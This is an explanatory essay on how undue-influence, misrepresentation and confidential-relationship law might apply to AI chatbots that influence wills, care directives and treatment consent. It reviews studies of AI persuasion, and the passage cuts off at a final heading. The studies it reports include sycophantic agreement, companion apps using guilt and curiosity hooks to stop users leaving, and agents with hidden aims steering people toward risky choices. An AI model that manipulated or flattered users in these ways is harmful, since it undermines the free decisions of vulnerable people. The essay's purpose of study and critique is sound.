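# AI persuasion and undue influence over wills, care directives and consent at the end of life

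## End-of-life decisions and the legal idea of undue influence

A court can set aside a will, a gift or another decision for undue influence if someone else's pressure or abuse of trust replaced the free choice of the person who made it. English judges developed the idea, and courts in the United States and Canada inherited it. In the reported cases, the influencer is a human being, such as a carer, a wife, a son who runs the family business or the head of a convent. People who are old, ill or grieving can now discuss the same decisions with conversational AI, a system that talks with users by text or voice and is built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce replies). Whether the old tests can set limits on such a system depends on how much influence judges allowed before they considered it undue, and for wills they allowed more than most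 people expect.

### Three kinds of decision

A will disposes of property after death and has no effect before then. While alive, the testator (the person who made the will) can change or cancel it if they still have the mental capacity to do so. The Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, has drafted a bill that would restate this freedom in modern words: a person who has made a will may "alter or revoke it" (quoted in Sloan, 2025, *Borkowski's Law of Succession*). After the testator dies, relatives who object can ask a court to refuse the will probate, which is official recognition that it is valid, but the testator can no longer give evidence about the reasons for it.

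A care directive, also called an advance directive, records a person's wishes about future medical treatment or names someone to decide for them. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of treatment binds doctors only after the patient has lost the capacity to decide, and the patient can withdraw it at any time before then. The refusal therefore takes effect at about the time the patient can no longer revise it. US states and Canadian provinces have their own forms and rules, and some states let patients revoke a living will regardless of their mental condition.

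Consent to treatment, or refusal of it, takes effect immediately. A patient can withdraw consent before an operation starts, and can reverse a refusal for as long as the treatment would still help. A court can return a house to the right heirs years later, but it can do nothing for a patient who has died after refusing a ventilator, so a challenge to a treatment decision is useful only if it comes before the physical harm.

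Where assisted dying is legal, it is also a matter of consent. England and Wales do not allow it. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons rejected a bill to permit it for terminally ill adults by 286 votes to 270, and Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) lists possible coercion of vulnerable people among the opponents' reasons. In contrast, more US states are allowing it. New York's law took effect on 5 August 2026. According to ABC7 New York's *New York's medical aid-in-dying law takes effect statewide* (2026), patients must be adults of sound mind, have an illness expected to cause death within six months, and be able to take the lethal dose without help. Because they take the dose themselves, they can back out until they swallow it. In September, Illinois became the 13th state to allow the practice, as CBS News' *Illinois becomes first Midwest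 state to allow medically assisted death* (2026) reported. Including the District of Columbia, almost a third of Americans live under such laws, according to CapRadio's *By September, nearly a third of Americans will live in states* (2026). Canada has allowed medical assistance in dying since 2016 and permits a clinician to give the drug.

### Four grounds of challenge

Lawyers who challenge a will tend to plead several overlapping grounds together. Pearce's *Undue Influence*, a chapter for probate practitioners, quotes a Victorian judge's remark that the grounds "very often merge into one another". They are still separate questions, and the court in a recent English case considered all four in relation to a single document.

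Anna Rea was 85, deaf in one ear and in a wheelchair when she made a will in December 2015. It left her London house to her daughter Rita, who had lived with her and cared for her since Anna's heart attack in 2009. An earlier will, nearly thirty years old, had divided everything equally between Rita and three sons. After Anna's death the sons argued that she lacked capacity, that she did not know and approve the will's contents, that Rita had turned her against them by fraud, and that Rita had unduly influenced her. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Rea v Rea* (2024) sets out what became of each argument.

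English judges assess a testator's capacity using the test from *Banks v Goodfellow*, an 1870 Queen's Bench case. The testator must be able to understand what a will does, roughly what property they have, and which people have a claim on them, and no disorder of the mind may be distorting their judgment of those people. Judging by the list in psychiatrist Dale Panzer's *Testamentary Capacity and Undue Influence*, American courts look for much the same things: the assets, the natural heirs and the general plan. A mistaken belief does not remove capacity. Sloan cites a 2021 High Court ruling that a delusion must be a false belief that is "irrational and fixed in nature", which excludes the ordinary mistake that someone would have given up on hearing the truth. Anna's family doctor examined her and found her capable, and the trial judge agreed.

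Knowledge and approval means that the testator understood that they were making a will and what its content and effect were. A person of sound mind can lack it, for instance if they sign pages that someone else prepared and nobody explained. Anna's solicitor went through the clauses with her in everyday language, and Anna had the draft changed before she signed, so this argument failed too.

Fraud means that somebody deceived the testator. In wills cases it is often "fraudulent calumny", which means poisoning the testator's mind against a person who would otherwise inherit. Maitland Chambers' *In the matter of the estate of Winifred Victoria Edwards* (2007) summarises a case from that year in which one son made false accusations against his brother and his brother's wife. The mother came to believe that the couple had put her in a nursing home to die, when in fact they had wanted her to come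 home with them. The court refused to uphold the will she then made. Fraudulent calumny requires the speaker to know that the accusation is false, or not to care whether it is. The judge in *Rea* found no calumny because Rita sincerely believed that her brothers had abandoned their mother's care, and that belief would have been enough even if it had been mistaken.

The remaining ground was undue influence, on which the sons won at trial. The judge relied on eight factors, including Anna's frailty and dependence, Rita's forceful personality, her part in arranging the solicitor, and both women's silence about the new will. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and upheld the will. It considered the factors one at a time and found that each fitted undue influence no better than it fitted two innocent explanations: Rita had encouraged her mother to change her will, which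 is lawful, or Anna had thought of it alone.

### Persuasion and coercion: Hall v Hall

The rule that people may try to persuade a testator goes back to a jury direction in Hall v Hall, an 1868 case. Nobody doubted that the testator was sane, and the only issue was whether he had made his will under his wife's undue influence. Sir James Wilde told the jury that a testator "may be led but not driven". He said that a wife, child or friend may appeal to the testator's affection, family ties, gratitude for past services, or pity for someone who will otherwise be destitute. But nobody may apply pressure that will "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment", a phrase the Court of Appeal quoted again in 2024.

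Under his test, nagging can be undue influence even without force or threats, if it goes so far that the testator gives in for the sake of peace and quiet and their own wishes no longer count. The jury found against the will, and the Pall Mall Gazette's *Undue Influence* drily reported that a nagging wife had turned out to be an undue influence.

Under Wilde's formula, a challenger must show both that the pressure overpowered the testator's volition and that it did so without convincing the testator's judgment. The victim he describes signs while still disagreeing. In Wingrove v Wingrove (1885), a later judge expressed that person's position as "this is not my wish, but I must do it". If the persuader has convinced the testator, who now really wants to make the gift, the will stands, even if the arguments were shabby and the jury would condemn them.

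How much pressure is too much depends on who is under it. The same judge in Wingrove said that for a person in the last days or hours of life, "mere talking" might so tire the brain that the patient would agree to anything for quietness' sake. Of the Victorian material that the Court of Appeal collected in Rea, this passage is probably the most useful for thinking about a machine that can talk indefinitely. The comparison is limited because most users can put down a phone, while a bedridden man cannot make a visitor leave.

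In American law, too, persuading a testator to write a will in a certain way is not undue influence, according to Justia's *Undue Influence Legally Invalidating a Will*, although some states presume undue influence when the testator had a relationship of trust with the person who benefits. Canada's common-law provinces inherited the English coercion test for wills.

### Abused trust: Allcard v Skinner

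English law has a second, wider doctrine for gifts people make while alive. It comes from equity, the body of rules judges developed to correct unfair results under the ordinary law, and its leading case is *Allcard v Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887.

Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood whose rules demanded poverty and obedience, and she made over her property to its superior, Miss Skinner. She left in 1879 and later sued to get the property back. She lost at the first hearing. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that, on the evidence, she was unusually intelligent, had known exactly what she was doing, and was a free agent. Under Hall v Hall, that evidence would have defeated her claim. The appeal judges, however, reasoned that a woman who had vowed to obey her superior, and who had no independent adviser, was in a relationship so open to abuse that her understanding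 of the gift was not enough to uphold it. She still lost, because a majority thought she had waited too long to complain, but the principle remained.

One of those judges, Lord Justice Cotton, explained that a court intervenes in such a case "not on the ground that any wrongful act has in fact been committed" but as a matter of public policy, to keep people from abusing relationships of trust. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) opens with this quotation. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, depended on a neighbour, Mrs Osborn, who shopped for him, cooked for him and visited him in hospital. He offered her his savings three times and she let the subject drop. The fourth time, she acted on the offer, and he gave her £297,005, nearly 92 per cent of his liquid assets. She never told him the total, and they did not discuss the tax bill of almost £50,000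 that cashing in the investments would bring. The judges accepted that he had meant to make the gift, but set it aside because nobody had shown that he made it "only after full, free and informed thought about it".

*Pesticcio v Huet and others*, an Estates Gazette report, describes a later appeal in which the recipient protested that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. The court answered that undue influence does not require a dishonest act.

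If Mr Pritler had left Mrs Osborn the same sum by will, his cousins would have had to prove that she coerced him. They would almost certainly have failed, since the idea was his and she had put him off for months. A single arrangement can also fall partly under each doctrine. Sloan describes Naidoo v Barton (2023), in which a couple made wills together and agreed by contract not to change them, which benefited a son who managed their affairs. The judge treated the contract as a lifetime transaction, applied the wider doctrine and set it aside, so the mother's later will could take effect.

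The Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* (May 2025) acknowledges that undue influence over a will is too hard to prove in England and Wales, and proposes letting courts infer it from reasonable suspicion. Neither doctrine exactly covers treatment decisions. In Re T (1992), the English Court of Appeal asked whether a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion, made after time alone with her mother, was really her own. This is close to Wilde's question, though the judges also gave weight to how strong a parent's influence may be.

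### Where a chatbot falls

People bring these decisions to several kinds of AI tool. General assistants answer questions about inheritance or a prognosis. Companion chatbots offer an ongoing emotional relationship, so a will may come up after months of nightly conversation. Care-planning tools take a patient through questions about future treatment and help turn the answers into a directive. Will-drafting tools do the same for property, and more people could use them if England and Wales accept electronic wills, as the Law Commission recommends. In June 2026 a justice minister told the Commons that electronic wills might lead more people to make a will, but Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records no decision yet.

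A chatbot rarely threatens anyone, and it cannot withhold a meal or stand over a bed. It influences people mostly by seeming to convince them, through reasons, reassurance and frequent agreement. Under Hall v Hall, persuasion that convinces the testator's judgment does not invalidate a will.

Imagine a widow with a clear mind who tells a companion chatbot every evening that her sons never ring. The chatbot takes her side, because language models tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. After some weeks it begins to suggest that a will should reward the people who turn up. She sees a solicitor, explains her reasons well, and cuts out her sons. She has capacity, and she knows and approves every clause. Fraud requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false or does not care whether it is, and it is unclear what either would mean for a language model.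 If asked about coercion, she would sincerely say that the will is her own wish.

Under the reasoning in *Rea*, her will stands. That result is defensible, because a human friend who agreed with her every night would have done nothing unlawful, and freedom to make a will includes freedom to listen to bad advice. The word "convincing" makes the case uncomfortable. Wilde seems to have assumed that a testator who is convinced has weighed something. Weeks of agreeable replies might produce the same conviction with very little weighing, and his test does not distinguish between the two. The question from *Hammond*, whether the thought was full, free and informed, would at least address the difference. But in England and Wales that question applies to lifetime gifts, and a court reaches it only after finding a relationship of trust.

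## How a conversation with an AI can change a choice

Wilde's test distinguishes pressure that overpowered a testator from arguments that convinced them, so a court would want to know how chatbots influence people. Researchers study this by randomly assigning some people to talk to an AI and others to something different, then comparing what the groups think or do afterwards. They look for steering, a measurable shift towards one option that comes from the system and not from users' own stated values. So far they have mostly studied it in politics, money and personal quarrels, not in wills or medical treatment.

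### Many claims, some of them false

The biggest experiments are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the models which side to argue for. A control group gave ratings without a persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, left people 11.8 points closer to its side than the control group. The difference was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3.

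GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after a chat with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. If a testator signs a will in the week of the conversation and is less persuaded later, the will still stands until they go to the trouble of changing it.

To find out how the models persuaded people, the researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions. Some were told to tell stories, some to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and some to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when a model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. The moral approach did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more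 persuasion.

Automated checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one version of Meta's Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims.

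The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped run this research, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* announced its publication in *Science*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, concludes that models generally become more persuasive as they grow, and that training them to persuade increases the effect further but often makes them less accurate. The stronger models released since then are probably more persuasive too, but a model's general ability isn't enough to determine how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times more computing power in training would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

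All these models were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. When AISI compared people who researched political questions with an AI and people who used a search engine, both groups came to believe more true things and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Asking a general assistant what happens to a house if its owner leaves no will is closer to that experiment than to a nine-minute conversation with a model instructed to persuade.

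### Tailoring to the person

The political experiments give little support to the common fear that a system which knows a person well will find the one argument that works on them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring, which used people's starting opinions and in some cases details such as age and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one point. Other researchers have found larger effects when they matched messages to psychological profiles, so the question is still open.

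Political persuasion may be a poor guide here, because a companion chatbot has personal details about its user, such as that a son never rings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google DeepMind, came closer to that situation. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, another's had summaries of them, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life and character.

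Tailoring did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, and on the first day it made them less willing to take its advice. Repeated use mattered more, with closeness and willingness to take advice rising slightly each day in all three groups. By the end of the week, people in the group without memory and the group with conversation summaries felt less comfortable seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. In the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady.

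The drop in comfort with human advisers deserves more attention than the weak result for tailoring. In *Hammond*, the absence of independent advice was one reason the court set the gift aside, and in this study five days of helpful conversation made people slightly less inclined to seek such advice. The study was too short to show whether the trend levels off in the second week or continues for months.

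Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes.

### Taking the user's side

A sycophantic AI can sway people without being instructed to persuade them. In research that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, several language models gave more sycophantic personal advice than members of the public did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people in a conflict with someone else were less willing to take steps to repair it after sycophantic advice than after advice from a less flattering model. Their willingness was 28% lower in an experiment with a hypothetical chat and 10% lower in one with a live chat.

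They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. One possible mechanism is that it less often prompted them to consider the other person's perspective.

This experiment is the closest to the case of the widow whose companion chatbot agreed that her sons neglected her. The live figure of 10% is the better guide to her case, and it is modest. It also measures only what people intended right after a conversation, which is very different from actually cutting a son out of a will. Still, the direction of the effect is worrying. A human friend might at some point suggest ringing the sons, but a provider has a commercial reason not to build a chatbot that would do so if users prefer one that agrees with them.

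### Emotional appeals and the difficult goodbye

Many people already use AI for company. AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that a third had used it for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day. AISI also found that when a companion service went down, posts in an online forum for the service's users rose to more than 30 times the usual number. Many of the posts described anxiety, low mood or lost sleep.

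A chatbot's warmth seems to make people want to return more than it helps them. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with chatbots that avoided one. Those that sought one lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more during a conversation, but the effect shrank with repetition and brought no lasting benefit to their wellbeing. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen describes people who want more of the companionship while enjoying it less.

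The most detailed evidence on emotional pressure concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model hold short conversations with six companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one of six tactics to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness aid, never did, so a companion app can evidently work without these tactics.

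De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one scripted reply. They could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read the same replies and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The table shows the results. The shares in its second column total more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

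| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
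| Describing physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Carrying on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | – | 16 seconds | 46 |

The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people in the chat longest. They sent an average of 3.6 further messages after it, compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The hint worked by making people curious, while the other tactics worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. Among the people who wrote again, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% did so politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot.

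The clumsy tactics, which were talk of restraint and pleas of neediness, made people want to quit the app, warn others about it and see its maker taken to court. The hint provoked none of these reactions, although people recognised it as somewhat manipulative when asked. So a provider or regulator who relied on complaints to find harmful tactics would probably miss the most effective one.

Someone who stays in a chat to be polite slightly resembles Wilde's testator who gives in for peace and quiet, though these people gave up only a minute or so of their time rather than property. Guilt, which one might expect to matter most with wills, did not explain the effect, and De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that a single short chat could produce guilt. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesize, without measuring it, that long relationships are different,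 partly because they have no natural end. They quote a user of the companion app Replika who worried about what would happen to the chatbot when the user could no longer talk to it, and who wanted to make sure it could go on. A worry like that could plausibly influence what someone puts in a will.

### Money, health and one-sided information

In two experiments from 2026, a model with a hidden aim talked to people about practical decisions. The larger one, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented supplements for a problem such as poor sleep. A third of them talked to a model instructed to push one option with manipulative tactics such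 as guilt, fear and false urgency. Another third talked to a model that had the same aim but was instructed not to deceive. The rest had no AI and read cards that favoured one option.

The conversations had a strong effect on choices about money. Among people who first preferred the other fund, 65% changed sides after talking to the manipulative model and 62% after talking to the more honest one, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. People who had talked to a model were also more willing to stake a small real bonus on their choice (about 60% against 52%). On health, 55% changed sides after talking to the manipulative model, 41% after talking to the more honest one and 46% after reading the cards, and the difference between the last two could be chance. The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it dull and repetitive, which is how participants rated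 it, and that the cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually convincing.

The health result offers a provider only limited reassurance. It comes from one model and an invented sleeping tablet, and the provider can change the caution that may explain it.

In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies and the other model in 9%, yet the two were about equally persuasive. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of mind, while casting doubt on other sources and disparaging other people were associated with more. These are only correlations, but an app that tells a lonely man his family cannot be trusted is using the tactics associated with more change of mind.

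The cards also bear on subtler forms of influence, such as choosing which points to present. In the money and health tasks, everyone first read a short description of both options, including the drawbacks of each. The cards then gave three points in favour of one option and three against the other. Nearly half of the readers who had preferred the supplement the cards argued against switched. Some might have switched anyway, and because no group read balanced cards, the experiment cannot show how much of the change was due to the selection of points. Still, it suggests that a few points may be enough to change a choice. A chatbot could explain the comforts of dying at home, never mention a trial of treatment in hospital, and still be accurate in every sentence. It could also favour an option by mentioning it first, which the cards did not test, or by presenting it as the default, a familiar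 problem with care directives.

In the smaller experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 American adults sought advice from an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent concealed a harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After seven to ten messages, people's beliefs had moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards that aim. On average, they gave the agent 5 out of 7 for having good intentions.

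Another group had the same conversations with live warnings that named each tactic and its aim, and their beliefs moved only 3.3 points. This is encouraging, but the warnings were based on the agent's own plan, which recorded the tactic it was about to use and which no real user has. When the researchers used a language model to spot the tactics from the text alone, its answers barely agreed with those of human judges.

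### Old and seriously ill people

Most of these participants came from online panels, where people take surveys for pay. Taking part means reading a screen, typing and concentrating for up to half an hour, which many people in hospices and care homes cannot do. In the study by Smith and colleagues, 14 of the 488 participants were over 65. In the experiments on goodbyes, the average age was between 42 and 46. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues list the exploitation of vulnerable people as a subject for future work. If an expert witness told a court that chatbots shift opinions by ten points, that figure would describe paid volunteers arguing about politics. The figures above therefore provide almost no direct evidence about how a chatbot would affect a frail woman of 85.

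Extrapolating from these experiments could underestimate or overestimate how much an AI would influence end-of-life choices. Someone who is exhausted or in pain may have less energy to argue back, and Smith and colleagues found that, in the group with live warnings, people who went along with the agent tended to move furthest. Isolated people may also talk to a chatbot for far longer than any experiment has lasted. But most people know their children much better than they know a transport policy, and views based on decades of experience are probably harder to shift.

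Whether a conversation changes a decision also depends on how close the person already is to changing their mind. A shift of ten points on a 100-point scale alters a decision only for someone near the middle. The same conversation might change the will of a woman torn between two nieces and have no effect on the will of a man who has always meant his wife to have the house.

### Misrepresentation instead of coercion

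In much of this evidence, people were convinced, in something like Wilde's sense. Facts from a model persuaded them most, and appeals to guilt or fear persuaded them less. The literature review in *Tailored to you* mentions a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice. People seldom took advice that came with bad reasons, so they were giving the reasons at least some weight. In England and Wales, someone who challenged a will by claiming that a chatbot had coerced the testator would usually be arguing against the best evidence of how such influence works.

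Misrepresentation fits better than undue influence because nobody has to show that pressure overpowered anyone. In English contract law, a misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to make an agreement. The person misled can often undo the agreement, even if the speaker believed the statement. Suppose a chatbot tells a man in Leeds that his unmarried partner will automatically inherit their home, which he owns alone, so he uses his will only to leave his savings to his brother. The statement is false in England and Wales, so he has relied on wrong information, although nothing overpowered his judgment.

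However, the nearest ground for challenging a will is fraud, which is ruled out if the speaker sincerely believed what they said, as the speaker did in *Rea*. If a court treated a chatbot's honest-looking mistakes the same way, the man's will would stand.

Proving that the false statement changed the will could be just as hard. In the most persuasive of the political conversations, six or seven of the 22 claims were false, and the false claims did not seem to be especially persuasive. Anyone defending a will made after a conversation like that could argue that the true claims alone would have persuaded the person who made it. The man in Leeds has a stronger case, because his will makes sense only if the one false statement is true.

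Misrepresentation also requires a statement, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot that describes one option accurately and leaves out the rest. It does not cover the widow's case, because her chatbot may never have stated a fact about her sons.

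## Whether a person and a chatbot can be in a confidential relationship

The rules on coercion and misrepresentation don't cover the widow whose companion chatbot sided with her against her sons. The rules on abused trust might, because they require neither a threat nor a false statement, but they do require a confidential relationship. In such a relationship, one person trusts, relies on or submits to another so much that courts look closely at transactions between them. Judges developed the tests for it with doctors, husbands and adult daughters in mind. Much of the wording could also cover a chatbot, though it fits some chatbots far better than others.

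### The American and English tests

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements, which summarise American law and bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 8.3 of its Restatement (Third) of Property deals with undue influence over wills and gifts. Under comment f to that section, a court presumes undue influence if the alleged wrongdoer was in a confidential relationship with the donor and the circumstances of the transfer were suspicious. Comment g divides confidential relationships into three types, which can overlap:

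- In a fiduciary relationship, one person already has a legal duty to act for the other's benefit. Lawyers, trustees and guardians have such a duty, and so does an unpaid relative who acts under a power of attorney.
- In a reliant relationship, the donor "was accustomed to being guided by the judgment or advice" of the other person, or was justified in believing that the other person would act in the donor's interest. The examples are a financial adviser with a customer and a doctor with a patient.
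- In a dominant-subservient relationship, the donor gives way to the other person's dominant influence, as an ill or feeble person might with a hired carer or an adult child.

The Idaho Supreme Court's *Gestner v. Divine* (2022) shows how demanding these categories can be. Marjorie, who lived with her daughter Julie, had changed a family trust to cut out her stepchildren. They argued that she depended on Julie for housing, food, transport and medical care, and that Julie controlled her money. The court adopted the presumption in comment f and treated the existence of a confidential relationship as a question of fact, but it found no such relationship. Julie was not Marjorie's fiduciary, because nothing showed that Marjorie was a beneficiary of the trust when she signed the change. Marjorie was not subservient either. Witnesses said she went parasailing and skydiving, and she had been "convincingly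 insistent" that Julie did not tell her what to do.

The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls explained that the law presumes influence in a few relationships, including those between solicitor and client, trustee and beneficiary, and medical adviser and patient. Nobody can rebut this presumption, but it covers only the existence of influence, not its abuse.

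In every other relationship, including marriage, the person complaining has to prove that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party gained ascendancy over them. Lord Nicholls refused to list the relationships that might qualify. The relationship between a bank and its customer normally doesn't, but it may in exceptional cases. He added that the doctrine also covers the exploitation of a vulnerable person, and that no single test decides when it applies. The transaction must also call for an explanation, since otherwise courts would have to suspect undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present.

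In a state that follows section 8.3, a confidential relationship can help a challenger defeat a will. *Undue Influence In Focus* (Dutton and Brown, 2025) points out that the English presumption does not apply in probate disputes.

### Three products under the tests

The table applies the tests to three products. Its entries are predictions, and a court would decide each case on its own facts.

| Test | General assistant, used now and then | Companion chatbot, used daily for a year | Care-planning tool supplied by a hospital |
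|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary (US) | No | Not under the settled categories | Not the tool itself |
| Reliant (US) | Rarely | Yes, if the user follows its advice on the matter in dispute | Probably |
| Dominant-subservient (US) | No | Hard to prove | Unlikely |
| Presumed influence (England and Wales) | No | No | Arguable, through the hospital's doctors |
| Proved trust and confidence (England and Wales) | Only on unusual facts | Plausible | Probably |

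A general assistant is in roughly the position of Lord Nicholls's bank. Whether its relationship with a person is confidential depends much more on how the person uses it than on how the product is labelled. Someone who asks it once about inheritance tax is like a customer at the bank's counter, but a man who shows it every letter about his pension and does what it recommends has become accustomed to its guidance.

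A companion chatbot fits most naturally under reliance, but a challenger would face two difficulties. First, the user's trust may not extend to the subject in dispute. Lord Nicholls's usual case involves trust about a person's financial affairs, and Idaho's older presumption, for beneficiaries who are also fiduciaries, requires some link between the fiduciary's role and the disputed document. A woman who has talked to a chatbot about her grief every night for a year may not have trusted it about her house. Second, a sycophantic chatbot that repeats the user's own opinions is not obviously guiding her, so the challenger would want evidence that the chatbot introduced the idea of rewarding the people who turn up.

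Dominance looks even harder to establish. Marjorie relied on Julie for housing and meals, yet the court did not find her subservient, and a chatbot provides neither. A user also has a kind of control over a chatbot that no patient has over a carer. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use companions and assistants, describes a woman who felt something like regret and loss over her chatbot but could reset the course of the relationship whenever she chose. English law may be more accommodating, because someone can exploit a vulnerable person without dominating them.

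An AI companion could conceivably hold a fiduciary role. In *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, Huntington (2026) asks whether people can name an AI companion as their health care proxy, the person who makes medical decisions for them when they cannot. If a state allowed this, the companion's role would closely resemble that of the friend with a power of attorney in comment g.

Patients' trust in the hospital extends to its tool. A patient who gets the tool from a nurse may not distinguish its suggestions from the ward's advice, and English law presumes that medical advisers have influence over their patients. A confidential relationship is therefore easiest to show for this product, but it may matter least here because both doctrines developed around gifts and bargains, and a directive about ventilation gives the hospital no property. The relationship would matter much more if the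 patient also left the hospital money.

### Facts that would count

Reliance on the chatbot for decisions probably carries the most weight, because comment g refers to it in almost those words. In a UK survey of 750 people, about one in five had at least once followed a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025). Following a chatbot's advice once does not establish a habit, so a challenger would need to show a pattern, preferably one that included decisions about money or family.

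Frequent contact over a long period helps to show such a pattern. RVCC's *Real Assent*, a chapter from an American textbook, includes a case about Mr Shea, who lived alone and depended on house calls from his physician, Dr Hodge. The court held that regular treatment of a chronically ill person over two years establishes a confidential relationship. A year of nightly conversation with a chatbot probably involves more hours of contact than Dr Hodge's visits did, although he also had a doctor's authority. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, suggests that companionship may deepen through sustained use alone, even if the user reveals little personal information.

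People seem to confide in almost any chatbot, so sharing secrets with one is weak evidence of a confidential relationship, though lawyers might expect it to be strong. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68.2, against 41.9 to 49.5 for the other signs of attachment. Their comfort was high even with chatbots that the researchers had steered away from forming a relationship. However, *How AI Companionship Develops* does link willingness to disclose with greater dependence.

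The evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot's memory of past conversations makes people feel closer to it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who over-rely on companion chatbots, advises designers that remembered details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds, and that users should have clear ways to delete this information. But in the five-day trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot.

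Marketing is relevant to the other half of the reliance test, whether the user was justified in expecting the system to act in their interest. Advertising an app as a friend or adviser encourages that belief, and a public body can strengthen it by supplying the system. *AI Companions and Family Law*, by Columbia Law School professor Clare Huntington, describes how New York State's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older adults. The program began with 900 devices and now has a permanent budget line of $700,000. Someone who received a companion from the agency responsible for their welfare could reasonably think it would act in their interest.

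The last consideration is the displacement of human advisers. Marjorie's lawyer had met her without Julie in the room, which counted heavily against her stepchildren. A user who has stopped consulting anyone except a chatbot has no such witness. But meeting a solicitor would not always be enough for the transaction to stand. Lord Nicholls warned that a person may understand a gift completely and still be acting under someone's influence, so a court has to ask whether the advice freed them from that influence.

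### Attachment as a legal concern

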